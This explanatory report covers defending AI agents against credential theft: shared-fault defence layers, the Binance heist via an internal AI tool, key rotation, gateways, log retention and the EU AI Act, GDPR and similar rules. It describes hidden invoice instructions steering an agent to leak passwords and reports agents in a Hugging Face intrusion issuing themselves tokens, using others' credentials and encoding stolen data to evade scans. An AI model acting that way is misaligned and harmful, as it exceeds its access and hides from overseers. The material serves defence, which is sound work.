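Several imperfect layers can give very good protection if they fail independently. For example, if three such layers each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that one shared fault disables all three in 2% of cases, and that they work as before the rest of the time:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021, or about 2.1%

A fault that seems minor makes the combination about 21 times worse. Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps.

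| Arrangement | Attacks that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a shared fault | 2.1% |
| Four layers with the same shared fault | 2.0% |
| Three layers, one of them outside the shared fault | 0.3% |

Moving one existing layer out of reach of the fault therefore does far more good than buying a fourth.

The bookkeeper's agent relies on the same harness to enforce the permission settings, show the approval prompt and write the trace. The harness runs under an account whose files the agent can edit, so an injected instruction that changed the harness's settings could weaken all three at once. A block on outgoing traffic in the office's network equipment would still work, and so would a decoy password.

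Layers can also share a weakness when each one is working as designed. If the same language model scans the invoices, checks the tool calls and sorts the alerts, a sentence that gets past it in one layer may get past it in all three. Attackers look for wording that gets past every layer, so the 10% of attacks that each layer misses will overlap more than they would by chance. The 0.1% figure is best treated as a lower limit on the combined miss rate, which real systems don't reach.

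### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the report Binance published on 3 November. In September, a Binance software engineer ran a coding assignment from a fake job interview on a work computer and installed hidden malware. On 20 October, the hackers used that computer to get into the AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency.

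The published accounts do not make clear how much access the tool had. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describes the same step, but neither account gives the tool's name, purpose or permissions. The tool may have been able to run commands on other employees' computers. It may have passed on files or instructions that the colleagues' own software then ran, much as the invoice did. Or it may have had stored credentials that the attacker could extract. A tool that could run commands would need narrower permissions, while one that passed on instructions would need checks on where its content came from. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the access was too broad, though a company would probably rebuild any tool that an attacker had used.

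In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element and lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the ordinary ones. A token on the computer of a wallet engineer, Engineer A, carried this permission, which allowed the token's holder to install and start programs on Binance's systems. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported that the attacker had submitted unauthorised withdrawals through such a program and that there was no evidence of stolen wallet keys. The attacker didn't need the keys, because the token gave access to a system that could already request withdrawals.

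Segal advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Segal says this "removes the entire attack", which is true of the fake assignment but not of an earlier attack in June, when the same attackers infected Engineer A's previous computer through a search advertisement for a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew what the engineer did for work.

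In the final step, on 29 October, the attacker logged on to the computer of Engineer C, the other wallet engineer, and used Engineer A's stolen credentials from there. A log that recorded both the credential's owner and the computer would show the mismatch. According to Muncaster, this happened between 17:15 and 19:56, and the first theft came at 20:05. If all the times are in UTC, an alert on the mismatch would have given Binance between nine minutes and nearly three hours to act before the first theft. A rule that tied each token to its owner's computer would have blocked the request, although the attacker also controlled Engineer A's computer and could have tried again from there.

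Binance did get an alert, but only after the theft had started, because the alert was for large transfers. Within four minutes the attacker had moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets. Binance suspended withdrawals, the obvious way for an exchange to stop a theft, but AsiaOne reports that this alone could not stop all the transfers. Binance also had to cancel the attacker's authorisations, but it had no procedure for doing so and had to write one during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56, almost four hours after the first.

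## How do logs work with credential rotation?

In the invoice example, the attacker already has the passwords, so the only repair is to replace them. A log lets someone start sooner and replace fewer credentials.

### Four ways a credential stops working

| Measure | What happens | Effect on a thief with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The credential stops working at a time set in advance | Loses access then, even if nobody noticed the theft |
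| Scheduled rotation | The owner replaces the credential on a fixed date | Keeps access until the owner cancels the old one |
| Emergency rotation | The owner replaces it because of a suspected theft | Loses access as soon as the owner cancels the old one |
| Revocation | The owner cancels it, with or without a replacement | Loses access at once, as does every program that still uses it |

Rotation stops a thief only when someone cancels the old credential, and that step is easy to forget. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) examined 2,903 leaked Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys that still worked. In 398 cases, the same user also had a newer key. Some of the newer keys may have had a different purpose, but wherever someone had created one as a replacement, a thief could still use the old key.

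### How long a stolen key stays useful

If a company replaces a key every T days and cancels the old one immediately, a thief who steals the key at a random moment can use it for up to T days, or T/2 on average. For a 90-day key, the average is 45 days.

Now suppose someone discovers the theft and cancels the key D days after it happened, where D is the detection time plus the response time. The thief loses access at the scheduled replacement or the cancellation, whichever comes first. If D is no longer than T:

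average exposure = D − D² / (2T)

Suppose a key is replaced every T days and the response to a theft takes D days. The scheduled replacement comes first with probability D/T, and in those cases the thief can use the key for D/2 days on average. Otherwise the thief can use it for all D days. For a 90-day key and a two-day response, the overall average is 2 − 4/180, or about 1.98 days.

| Lifetime of the key | Nobody notices the theft | Cancellation after 2 days | Cancellation after 1 hour |
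|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 1.98 days | 1 hour |
| 30 days | 15 days | 1.93 days | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours | 59 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Replacing a key every 30 days instead of every 90 shortens exposure by 30 days if nobody notices the theft, but by only about an hour if someone responds within two days. Scheduled rotation therefore helps mainly when the logs don't record a theft or their readers don't notice it.

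Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent, which could take 1,800 actions at one a second. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion that involved about 17,600 actions. Delinea, which sells credential-management software, counts only 271 of them in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems (*Every credential was a read*, 2026). The agents needed thousands of failed attempts to find that route, but at one action a second, a thief who already knew it could take 271 steps in under five minutes.

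Assuming that a credential is stolen at a random moment in its lifetime often underestimates how long the thief can use it. If an agent receives a one-hour token at the start of a run and leaks it immediately, the thief has nearly the whole hour. At Hugging Face, the agents used the company's own system to issue themselves tokens valid for 24 hours, so they had the full 24 hours rather than an average of 12. A thief who still has access to the computer when the owner replaces a key can also read the new one.

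### How long leaked keys last in practice

Many keys have no replacement date. On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys that had worked when its scanners first found them, and 88% still worked. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers leaked credentials of many kinds. Of those that worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% still worked a year later. At that rate, owners would take roughly eight years to cancel half of the rest.

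Both companies sell tools for finding leaked credentials, and Truffle Security published its figures alongside a product launch. The figures are useful evidence that owners neglect leaked keys, but they are a poor measure of the danger. Truffle Security's median age of five years counts from when a key was created, not when it leaked, and covers only working keys whose age the scanner could read. Among the accounts whose spending it could check, the median bill for July was three cents. Most of these keys probably belong to abandoned experiments, so their owners have little reason to replace them, but 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account.

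Customers don't always replace a key after a warning, either. AWS had already restricted 929 of the working keys because it had found them in public. According to Techzine, AWS says it alerts customers and can restrict a key without immediately disrupting their systems, but that customers are responsible for replacing it. A restricted key can still log in, so some of the keys counted as working can no longer do much harm.

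A contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, kept dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public code repository for almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that nine automated warnings went unanswered, and that the AWS keys stayed valid for more than 48 hours after a journalist contacted the agency in May 2026. Those two days were only about 1% of the total exposure, but they may have been the riskiest because more people knew about the leak by then.

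Agents could make this backlog of old keys more dangerous because they can try all of them. OpenAI found that its agents had used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials in the attack on Hugging Face. Delinea puts the total at four accounts on four services. The agents relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another.

### Why a credential that an agent has read counts as exposed

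Suppose the log in the invoice example contained the read of `passwords.txt` but no outgoing message. The bookkeeper should still change the passwords.

By then the harness has already sent the passwords to the model, usually on another company's computers, and may have saved them in a transcript. The passwords also stay in the conversation for the rest of the run. If the agent later opens another invoice with hidden instructions, those instructions could get it to send the passwords out without reading the file again.

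The lack of a recorded message is also weak evidence that no data left the system. A script may have used a connection that nobody logged, or the agent may have disguised the text. According to Delinea, Hugging Face's first automated scan of the captured traffic found very few stolen credentials, and its investigators recovered about four times as many after reversing the agents' encoding.

Delinea counts a credential as compromised if an intruder could have read it, even if no one did. That is the right assumption when the company has no reliable record of file reads. Such a record would let the company distinguish the credentials the agent read from those it could have read but didn't.

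A strict version of this rule would be hard to follow because programming agents often open configuration files that contain keys, and replacing every such key the same day would leave a company little time for other work. The urgency depends on what the credential protects and what else the agent read during the run. A test database key read during a run with no outside material can probably wait for its scheduled replacement, but a bank password read just after a suspicious invoice needs replacing immediately.

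### Choosing what to replace

Suppose the bookkeeper's account can open 14 files that together contain 60 credentials. Nine of the credentials are in `passwords.txt`, and the others are in configuration files and old spreadsheets. The company has to replace every credential in any file that the agent read or could have read without leaving a record.

| File-access log | Credentials to replace | Work at 20 minutes each |
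|---|---|---|
| Covers all 14 files and contains one read, of `passwords.txt` | 9 | 3 hours |
| Covers 10 files; the other 4 contain 16 credentials | 9 + 16 = 25 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| None | 60 | 20 hours |

The log saves 17 hours of work in the best case. More importantly, the bookkeeper can change the bank password in the first 20 minutes instead of on the third day. The saving depends on the log recording every read of those files, including reads by scripts.

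The investigator then has to check what the nine passwords open. If one opens a shared mailbox that contains two more passwords, those two are also at risk. If the mailbox's log has no unexplained login since the theft, the investigator can rule those two out. Without that log, the list grows to 11, and the investigator has to repeat the check for the two new ones. At Hugging Face, a single read of one stored object gave the agents 136 keys. Within one second, one of those keys led to administrator access on two clusters (groups of servers that work together).

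Organizations often replace more credentials than their logs show were affected. CISA found no use of the leaked credentials outside its own environments, but it still replaced every credential in every environment that the contractor administered. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials first, then began a wider precautionary rotation. According to Delinea, the wider rotation included clusters that the agents had never accessed.

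Delinea argues that such caution is correct when credentials are long-lived and shared, because nobody can prove what an intruder didn't reach. Hugging Face had used one powerful credential on many clusters, so its records could not tie each use to a single cluster. After a large intrusion, then, a log is useful for deciding which credentials to replace first, but it is weaker evidence that any of them are safe to keep. The bookkeeper's employer has a simpler case because its file audit is complete and records only one read, so it can reasonably stop after replacing nine.

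### The order of emergency rotation

1. **Preserve the logs.** CISA saved a copy of the public repository when it took the original offline, and later used the copy to work out what had leaked. If the logs already go to outside storage, this step takes almost no time. If a theft is still in progress, it shouldn't delay the next step.
2. **Cut access.** Someone stops the agent and its scripts, disconnects the affected computer and suspends the accounts involved. CISA took its whole development environment offline. Without this step, the thief may be able to read each new credential as it appears.
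3. **Replace the keys that can issue other keys.** These include administrator accounts and the signing keys that make access tokens. For the bookkeeper, the email password comes first, because anyone who can read the mailbox can use password-reset links to get into many of the other accounts.
4. **Replace the rest, starting with those that could do the most harm.** The owner cancels each old credential at the same time, even if this briefly interrupts a service.
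5. **Watch for attempts to use the old ones.** An attempt comes either from the thief or from a legitimate program that nobody updated.

Suspending an account in step 2 is safer than deleting it, because deletion can remove the account's history. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that administrators can end its access without losing its audit records.

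After step 4, a cancelled credential works as a decoy, since no up-to-date program has a reason to use it. The source address of an attempt usually helps distinguish a thief from an old backup job. Keys make better decoys than passwords because many keys have an identifier that a service can safely log, while the log entry for a failed password login typically shows only that the password was wrong. Replaced credentials can also connect separate investigations, as they did for OpenAI and Hugging Face.

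CISA acknowledges that it had no response plan for leaks on GitHub or in cloud services and spent time writing one during the incident. Replacing the keys also took longer than it had expected because its systems were so interconnected. It now advises other organisations to prepare such plans and to maintain "well-tested key-management capabilities", but it doesn't recommend a particular rotation period. A company could start by replacing one important live key as an exercise and timing it. If this takes two days, the company should use a response time of at least two days in the exposure formula.

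### How rotation fails

Replacing every stolen token achieves little if the thief has the signing key, because the thief can keep making new ones. Services usually accept a token after checking its signature, without confirming with the issuing system that it created the token. The agents at Hugging Face stole such a key, but investigators saw them use the forged tokens only to read the agents' own private datasets.

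Comparing two logs can reveal a forged token in this situation. Delinea says there is no evidence to detect because a forged token looks the same as a genuine one, but that is true only of the token alone. If the issuing system gives every token a random number and records it, and the service logs the number of each token it accepts, a forged token's number will be in the service's log but not in the issuing system's. The thief could copy a genuine token's number, but then the service would log the same number from two places.

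Replacing a signing key is disruptive because every service that checks tokens needs the new one. In a scheduled rotation, services can accept both keys for a few days while old tokens expire. In an emergency, they have to reject the old key immediately, which logs out everyone whose token it signed.

Many applications hold an access token that lasts about an hour and a refresh token, often valid for weeks, that they exchange for new access tokens. Someone who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens after the first one expires, and on some services the refresh token still works after a password change. The issuing system's log can reveal the theft, for example by showing that an invoice agent's refresh token was still producing new access tokens at midnight when the agent had finished at 10:20.

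A thief may also have used the stolen credential to create other ways in, such as a new account or devices like those the agents registered on Hugging Face's network. Cancelling the credential prevents further registrations but doesn't normally remove devices already on the network. The responder has to remove these separately, and so needs a log of everything created with the credential.

Truffle Security found that 43% of the leaked keys it found appeared more than once, in places such as code repositories, datasets and software packages, so deleting one copy doesn't protect the owner. Cancelling the key makes every public copy useless, but it breaks any legitimate program that has a forgotten copy. The bookkeeper could make a worse mistake by typing the nine new passwords into the same `passwords.txt`, where they could be stolen again through next month's invoice.

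People also avoid rotating keys because they fear breaking something. GitGuardian's full report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), says that teams leave leaked credentials in place because replacing them could cause outages in live systems. A log of each key's use makes rotation less risky. Before a scheduled rotation, an administrator can list every program and address that used the key in the past few months and give each program the new key. Once the log shows no new uses of the old key, the administrator disables it and waits before deleting it. If a rarely used program then fails, the administrator can safely re-enable the old key for an hour, unless it was stolen, because re-enabling it would let the thief back in.

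### Short-lived tokens and credentials held by a gateway

Rotation repairs a leak after the fact. Tailscale, the company whose software the agents used to register those devices, describes two ways to make the leak matter less. In the first, a vault (a protected store for credentials) keeps the long-lived credential and issues temporary ones based on it. In the second, a gateway holds the credential and the agent never receives it:

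1. The agent sends a request under its own identity, without the service's password or key.
2. The gateway checks whether that agent may make the request.
3. It adds the credential and forwards the request to the service.
4. It records the agent, the user, the credential and the operation, and returns the reply without the credential.

| | Long-lived key with rotation | Short-lived token | Credential held by a gateway |
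|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can leak | A key that works for weeks or years | A token that works for minutes or hours | No credential for the service |
| How to end the agent's access | Replace the key and update every program that uses it | Stop issuing tokens and wait for the last one to expire | Change one rule |
| Most useful log | Reads and uses of the key | Tokens issued, with the run and user | Requests made, with the run and user |
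| Main weakness | Forgotten copies and broken services | A thief who can still request more tokens | One program holds many valuable credentials |

Tailscale says its gateway, if fully deployed, would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys and would have logged every attempt to use one. This is a sales claim about a product that Hugging Face wasn't using for those keys, but the mechanism is sound for any key that exists only inside the gateway. Tailscale also concedes that temporary credentials take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that most of its customers haven't yet looked at the gateway.

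An agent can still misuse a credential through a gateway. If the invoice agent can make payments through the gateway and follows an attacker's hidden instruction to pay them, the gateway will add the bank credential as usual unless a rule forbids the payment. But the attacker can't take the credential and use it elsewhere, and the employer can cut the agent off without changing the bank password. Delinea says one of its products is designed to disconnect a live session within five seconds of a rule change.

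The gateway also becomes a very attractive target because it holds the credentials in one place, like the stored object where Hugging Face's agents found them. It should run on a separate computer, or at least under an account whose files the agent can't read. Delinea acknowledges that the underlying credentials still exist and still need rotation. But only the gateway or vault holds them, so rotation means updating fewer places.

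With either method, the agent has to prove its identity before it can get a token or use the gateway. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox, because the agent seems to need a credential to get its first one. They propose giving the program a basic identity that grants no access to tools, and issuing further authority only after checking the user, the rules and the requested call. If that basic identity is itself a file on the bookkeeper's computer, the agent can leak it like any other password. Tying it to a security chip makes it much harder to copy. Tailscale offers this for its devices' keys but had to turn it off by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' hardware.

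Short-lived tokens also let a company end access for reasons other than a confirmed theft. Surapani and colleagues' reasons to revoke an agent's authority include the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, unusual calls and a detected injection. An invoice agent's token could expire when the agent delivers its summary, or as soon as a scan finds an injection hidden in white text.

Neither method would immediately help with `passwords.txt`, because it holds passwords for accounts that a person logs in to, and many websites accept only passwords. The bookkeeper could keep these passwords in a password manager that stays locked while the agent works.

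## What does logging cost, and what does the law require?

If a log is detailed enough to show which passwords an attacker took, those passwords can also be stolen from the log. If the harness in the invoice example saves full results, its trace contains all nine passwords in `passwords.txt`. The gateway's log, the company's log-search system and the backups of both may contain them too. Replacing the passwords makes those copies harmless. But no one investigates most of the credentials that agents read, so a typical credential isn't replaced, and the copy in the log still works.

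*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, Amazon's guidance for companies that run agents on AWS, lists logging credentials and personal data that appear in an agent's reasoning as a common mistake. These are easy to miss because a model can repeat a password anywhere in its output, including in a command or in its notes.

A central log can also let people get around a company's access rules. Suppose 200 employees each have an agent that can open only that employee's files, and five engineers can read the full log. Those five can read whatever any of the agents has read, including payroll files that the company restricts to two people.

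Full logging also takes up a lot of space. A harness sends the model the whole conversation with every request, so a log of complete requests contains the same text many times. If the bookkeeper's agent opens 40 invoices one at a time, each with 5 KB of text, the invoices alone take up 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 KB in the log. Saving each invoice once would take 200 KB. A harness can avoid the repetition by storing each passage once and referring to it by its fingerprint, which also leaves only one copy to protect or delete.

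### What a log reveals about employees

A file audit shows that a bookkeeper opened an invoice, but an agent's log can contain the bookkeeper's questions in their own words, the drafts they rejected, how long they took to answer each approval prompt, and the hours when they made no requests. If they asked the agent to help with an email about sick leave, the log contains that too. A manager could use this data to rank staff, even though the company collected it to investigate thefts.

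Employees who know this may take awkward tasks to a personal AI account, which the company doesn't log. Closer surveillance can therefore make the log less complete. A company can reduce the problem by banning the use of agent logs in performance reviews and by recording every search of the log, including those managers make out of curiosity.

### Hidden instructions in stored text

If the harness logs the invoice's white paragraph and the company keeps the log for a year, the instruction in that paragraph can still affect any AI that reads the log in that time. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct its July intrusion from logs, and others will probably do the same.

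An agent that reads logs may be a more valuable target than the invoice agent, because it can see the records of every run and any credentials in them. It should have no way to send data out and no access beyond the incident it is working on. Deleting the white paragraph from the log would remove the danger, but also the best evidence of what caused the theft.

### What each remedy gives up

Every way of making a log less dangerous also makes it less useful for some later investigation.

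| Remedy | What it does | Question it can make unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Replaces secrets and personal details with a label | Which of the nine passwords did the agent send? |
| Fingerprints instead of content | Shows whether two texts match without storing either | What was in a message that matches no known file? |
| Encrypted fields | Hide content from anyone without the key | What did the text contain, if the key is gone? |
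| Separate access rights | Let only a few people read the content | Which file did the agent open, if nobody with access is on duty? |
| Short retention | Deletes records after a fixed time | What happened in a run that nobody suspected until later? |
| Sampling | Records only some of the runs | Did any other run contact this address? |

**Redaction** works best before the log reaches storage. AWS says it is reliable only at that point, because once personal data is in a log, every later use of the log raises a data-protection concern. Redaction programs mostly look for patterns. Many cloud keys have a fixed format and are easy to find, but a password such as `Sunflower12` looks like ordinary text. If a program catches 99% of the 5,000 secrets that a company's agents read in a year, 50 still reach the log. A program can also remove too much, for example by deleting the web address in the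 white paragraph as a contact detail.

Using the same label each time a secret appears helps investigators. If `SECRET-4` replaces a password in both the file's contents and the outgoing message, an investigator can follow the password through the run without learning it.

Fingerprints are weaker when someone can guess the original. A thief who finds the fingerprint of a four-digit code can calculate the fingerprints of all 10,000 possible codes and look for the match. Fingerprinting each of the nine passwords is also less secure than fingerprinting the whole file, because the thief can test each password on its own. A keyed fingerprint prevents this as long as the company keeps the key away from the log.

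**Encryption** preserves all the text as long as the key exists, but it makes searching harder. To find every run that mentioned the attacker's web address, someone has to decrypt the text of every run first. But destroying a key makes every copy of the text unreadable, including those in backups. AWS recommends keeping compliance logs in locked storage, in a mode where no one can delete a record early. If a customer's medical details get into such a log by mistake, the company could be stuck with readable copies for years unless it had encrypted each record with a separate key.

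Separate access rights preserve all the evidence but can slow the response. The on-call responder should at least be able to see file names and addresses at night, and a second person can approve access to the text.

Recording only a sample of runs is enough to measure speed or cost, but it is likely to miss rare attacks. A company that records one run in ten has a 90% chance of missing an attack that happens once. If the same hidden instruction works in 12 monthly runs, the chance of recording at least one is 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%, and the company still won't know about the attacks in the runs it didn't record. A better approach is to keep a brief record of every run and the full text of runs with a refusal, a new outside address or a read of a credential file.

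AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years, depending on the regulations. This split is sensible, but if only the operational log contains file paths, nobody can find out after 90 days which files an agent opened.

### Whether the model provider still has a copy

Suppose the invoice theft happens on 1 March and the bank notices on 1 September that someone has misused a password. The company may hope that the provider of its AI model still has the conversation.

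A model provider almost certainly doesn't keep a long-term copy of what an agent sends and receives. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a 30-day limit for what customers send and receive through its API, with exceptions that include legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't retain conversation content by default except for certain models, which suggests that some copies disappear much sooner than 30 days.

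Some customers choose zero retention, which requires approval at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep no prompts or responses after processing a request, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic makes more exceptions. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may keep content when necessary to comply with the law or prevent misuse.

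Anthropic's zero-retention agreement also doesn't cover uploaded files, agents that Anthropic hosts, or its MCP connector, which lets the API call outside tools for a customer. If the invoice agent reached its file server through that connector, Anthropic could retain data from those calls despite the agreement.

Safety monitoring has recently become a reason to retain data for longer. A policy that Anthropic introduced on 9 June 2026 requires customers to accept 30-day retention to use its most capable models, which currently include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI explains that some misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, so a system that keeps no record of them can't detect it.

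Both companies now offer or plan a compromise in which the stored content stays under the customer's control. OpenAI previewed its version in August. Automated checks examine related interactions and report only the type and severity of a suspected risk to OpenAI's staff. Customers then investigate using the information in their own systems. A customer that saved nothing could receive an alert and have no way to find out what caused it.

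These arrangements are good for privacy, but they remove an outside copy that could be checked against the customer's log. If the bookkeeper's employer later has a dispute with a supplier, the employer may hold the only record of what its agent did.

A company should also check how one privacy setting affects another. For its Compliance API, Anthropic stores transcripts of local Cowork and Claude Code sessions for six years by default, but the company can set its own limit. Anthropic doesn't capture sessions under zero retention, and it stores transcripts for only 30 days if the customer has turned on Anthropic's safeguards for US health data.

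### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only summarises invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would normally be. Annex III also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so an employer that used AI to rate staff from its agents' logs could become subject to the rules.

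Splitting the work among several agents may not avoid this. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after its sale, and supervise its operation. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record the times of each use, the database checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

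Two further articles cover how long logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop the system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, and employers to inform workers before using it in the workplace.

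These duties were supposed to begin in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of all three articles unchanged.

| System | Logging duties begin |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
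| Older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore operate for years without an Article 12 log if its design stays much the same. Developers often replace the models inside agents, and it isn't obvious which replacements would count as a significant change.

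*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It recommends starting with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory is useful even for an agent the Act doesn't cover, because a company can't check a log for missing kinds of action until it knows which kinds the agent can take.

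*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, a log that contains only "approved" can't show whether a recruiter read the application first. The engineering argument is convincing, but Article 12 is vague enough that a company could dispute the legal one. Recording how recruiters exercise oversight would also mean monitoring them more closely.

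The six-month minimum may be too short for the people an agent affects. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's important actions to a person and contest them afterwards. An applicant who learns after eight months why an agent rejected them may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log.

### What the GDPR limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts logs that contain personal data. A company needs a legal basis for collecting the data, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and can't keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Network security can justify logging, but that doesn't automatically allow an employer to use the same records to judge someone's work.

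The GDPR sets no general time limit for keeping logs. France's data protection authority recommended in 2021 that organisations keep most logs for six months to a year, which fits the AI Act's minimum. People can ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim, but a possible future need is a much weaker reason to refuse.

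The GDPR can also make a detailed log more valuable. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data, but wasn't generally entitled to their names. An agent's log often contains the time of each read but not its purpose, so a company facing a similar request would need to link each read to the task behind it.

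### Health care, card payments and NIST

In the United States, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record activity in systems that hold electronic health data and to review those records regularly. The rule doesn't specify which fields a log must contain. These organizations must keep the documentation that the rule requires for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether that includes raw logs.

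A hospital that uses an agent needs a contract with the model's provider, and the contract may not cover every tool. Anthropic's health-data arrangement, for example, doesn't cover Claude Code. Anthropic's API blocks many requests that use features outside the arrangement but accepts some, such as those that use its browser tool, so a successful request doesn't prove that the contract covers it.

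The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is much more specific. Businesses that handle card data must log access to it and record the user, the type of event, the time, the outcome, where the event came from, and the data or resource affected. They must keep the logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The standard also generally bans storing a card's security code after a payment is authorised, even encrypted. If an agent reads an email that contains the code, saving that email in the harness's log can violate the standard.

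The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Its audit controls call for records of what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, along with the identity of the people and objects involved. Other audit controls cover reviewing logs, protecting them and responding when logging fails. One optional control limits personal information in audit records. NIST leaves the retention period to each organisation.

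NIST offers less guidance on agents so far. In 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how to identify agents and decide what they may do. The paper gathers questions for a future project and sets no requirements. Until firmer rules exist, an agent's log can satisfy the "user" field in an older standard by recording only the bookkeeper's name.

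### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an agenda for AI safety research from an international meeting in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles and assigns the work as follows:

- **Agent developers** build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, results and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved material. Developers also build a view in which users can inspect what the agent did for them.
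- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs, make tampering evident, and connect the records to alerts and incident response.
- **Whoever runs the layer that coordinates several agents** keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

This is a better division than leaving everything to the customer, because the bookkeeper's employer can't turn on a field that the developer never built. But when two companies' agents deal with each other directly, nobody runs a common layer, so nobody has the duty to make the two logs match. The companies would have to agree in their contract on a shared identifier for each exchange.

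The companion report also recommends logging a lot of sensitive material. Rejected plans and reasoning can contain the same secrets as the files an agent reads, and the report notes that attackers may target the logs. It doesn't specify retention periods that would limit this exposure.

It somewhat overstates what the law requires. It reports that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 clearly requires automatic logging, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence.

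### Rules that require a record but not a useful one

A simple test of each rule is whether it would make a company record the name `passwords.txt`.

| Rule | Shortest retention | Would it require the file's name? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Six months | Not expressly |
| HIPAA Security Rule | None clearly stated for raw logs | Not expressly |
| PCI DSS, for systems that handle card data | 12 months | Yes, if the standard covers the file |
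| NIST SP 800-53 | The organisation decides | Yes, if the organisation logs file reads |
| GDPR | None | No |

Under the AI Act and HIPAA, a company could keep six months of entries that contain only "read a file" and argue that it had a log. A regulator might well disagree, since both laws say what the log is for. But the company would find out only after an incident, when it would be too late to record a missing field needed to tell whether a rule was broken.

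Voluntary guidance can have the same weakness. AWS's list of standard fields includes the time, agent, type of operation, reason for the decision and outcome, but not the user or the file. AWS doesn't present the list as complete, so a company should add both.

### A retention choice for the invoice agent

Suppose the bookkeeper's employer is a small company in the EU whose agent runs once each working day, or about 250 times a year. The agent isn't high-risk, so the employer can choose its own periods within the GDPR's limits. A reasonable choice would be:

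| Record | Retention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time, user, agent, tool, file path, address, decision and fingerprints | 13 months | Covers a full year of accounts and a month to check them |
| Prompts and the model's replies, encrypted | 90 days | Most useful soon after a run, and the most revealing about the bookkeeper |
| Invoices | Fingerprint in the log, original file in the accounting archive | The company has to keep its invoices for tax purposes anyway |
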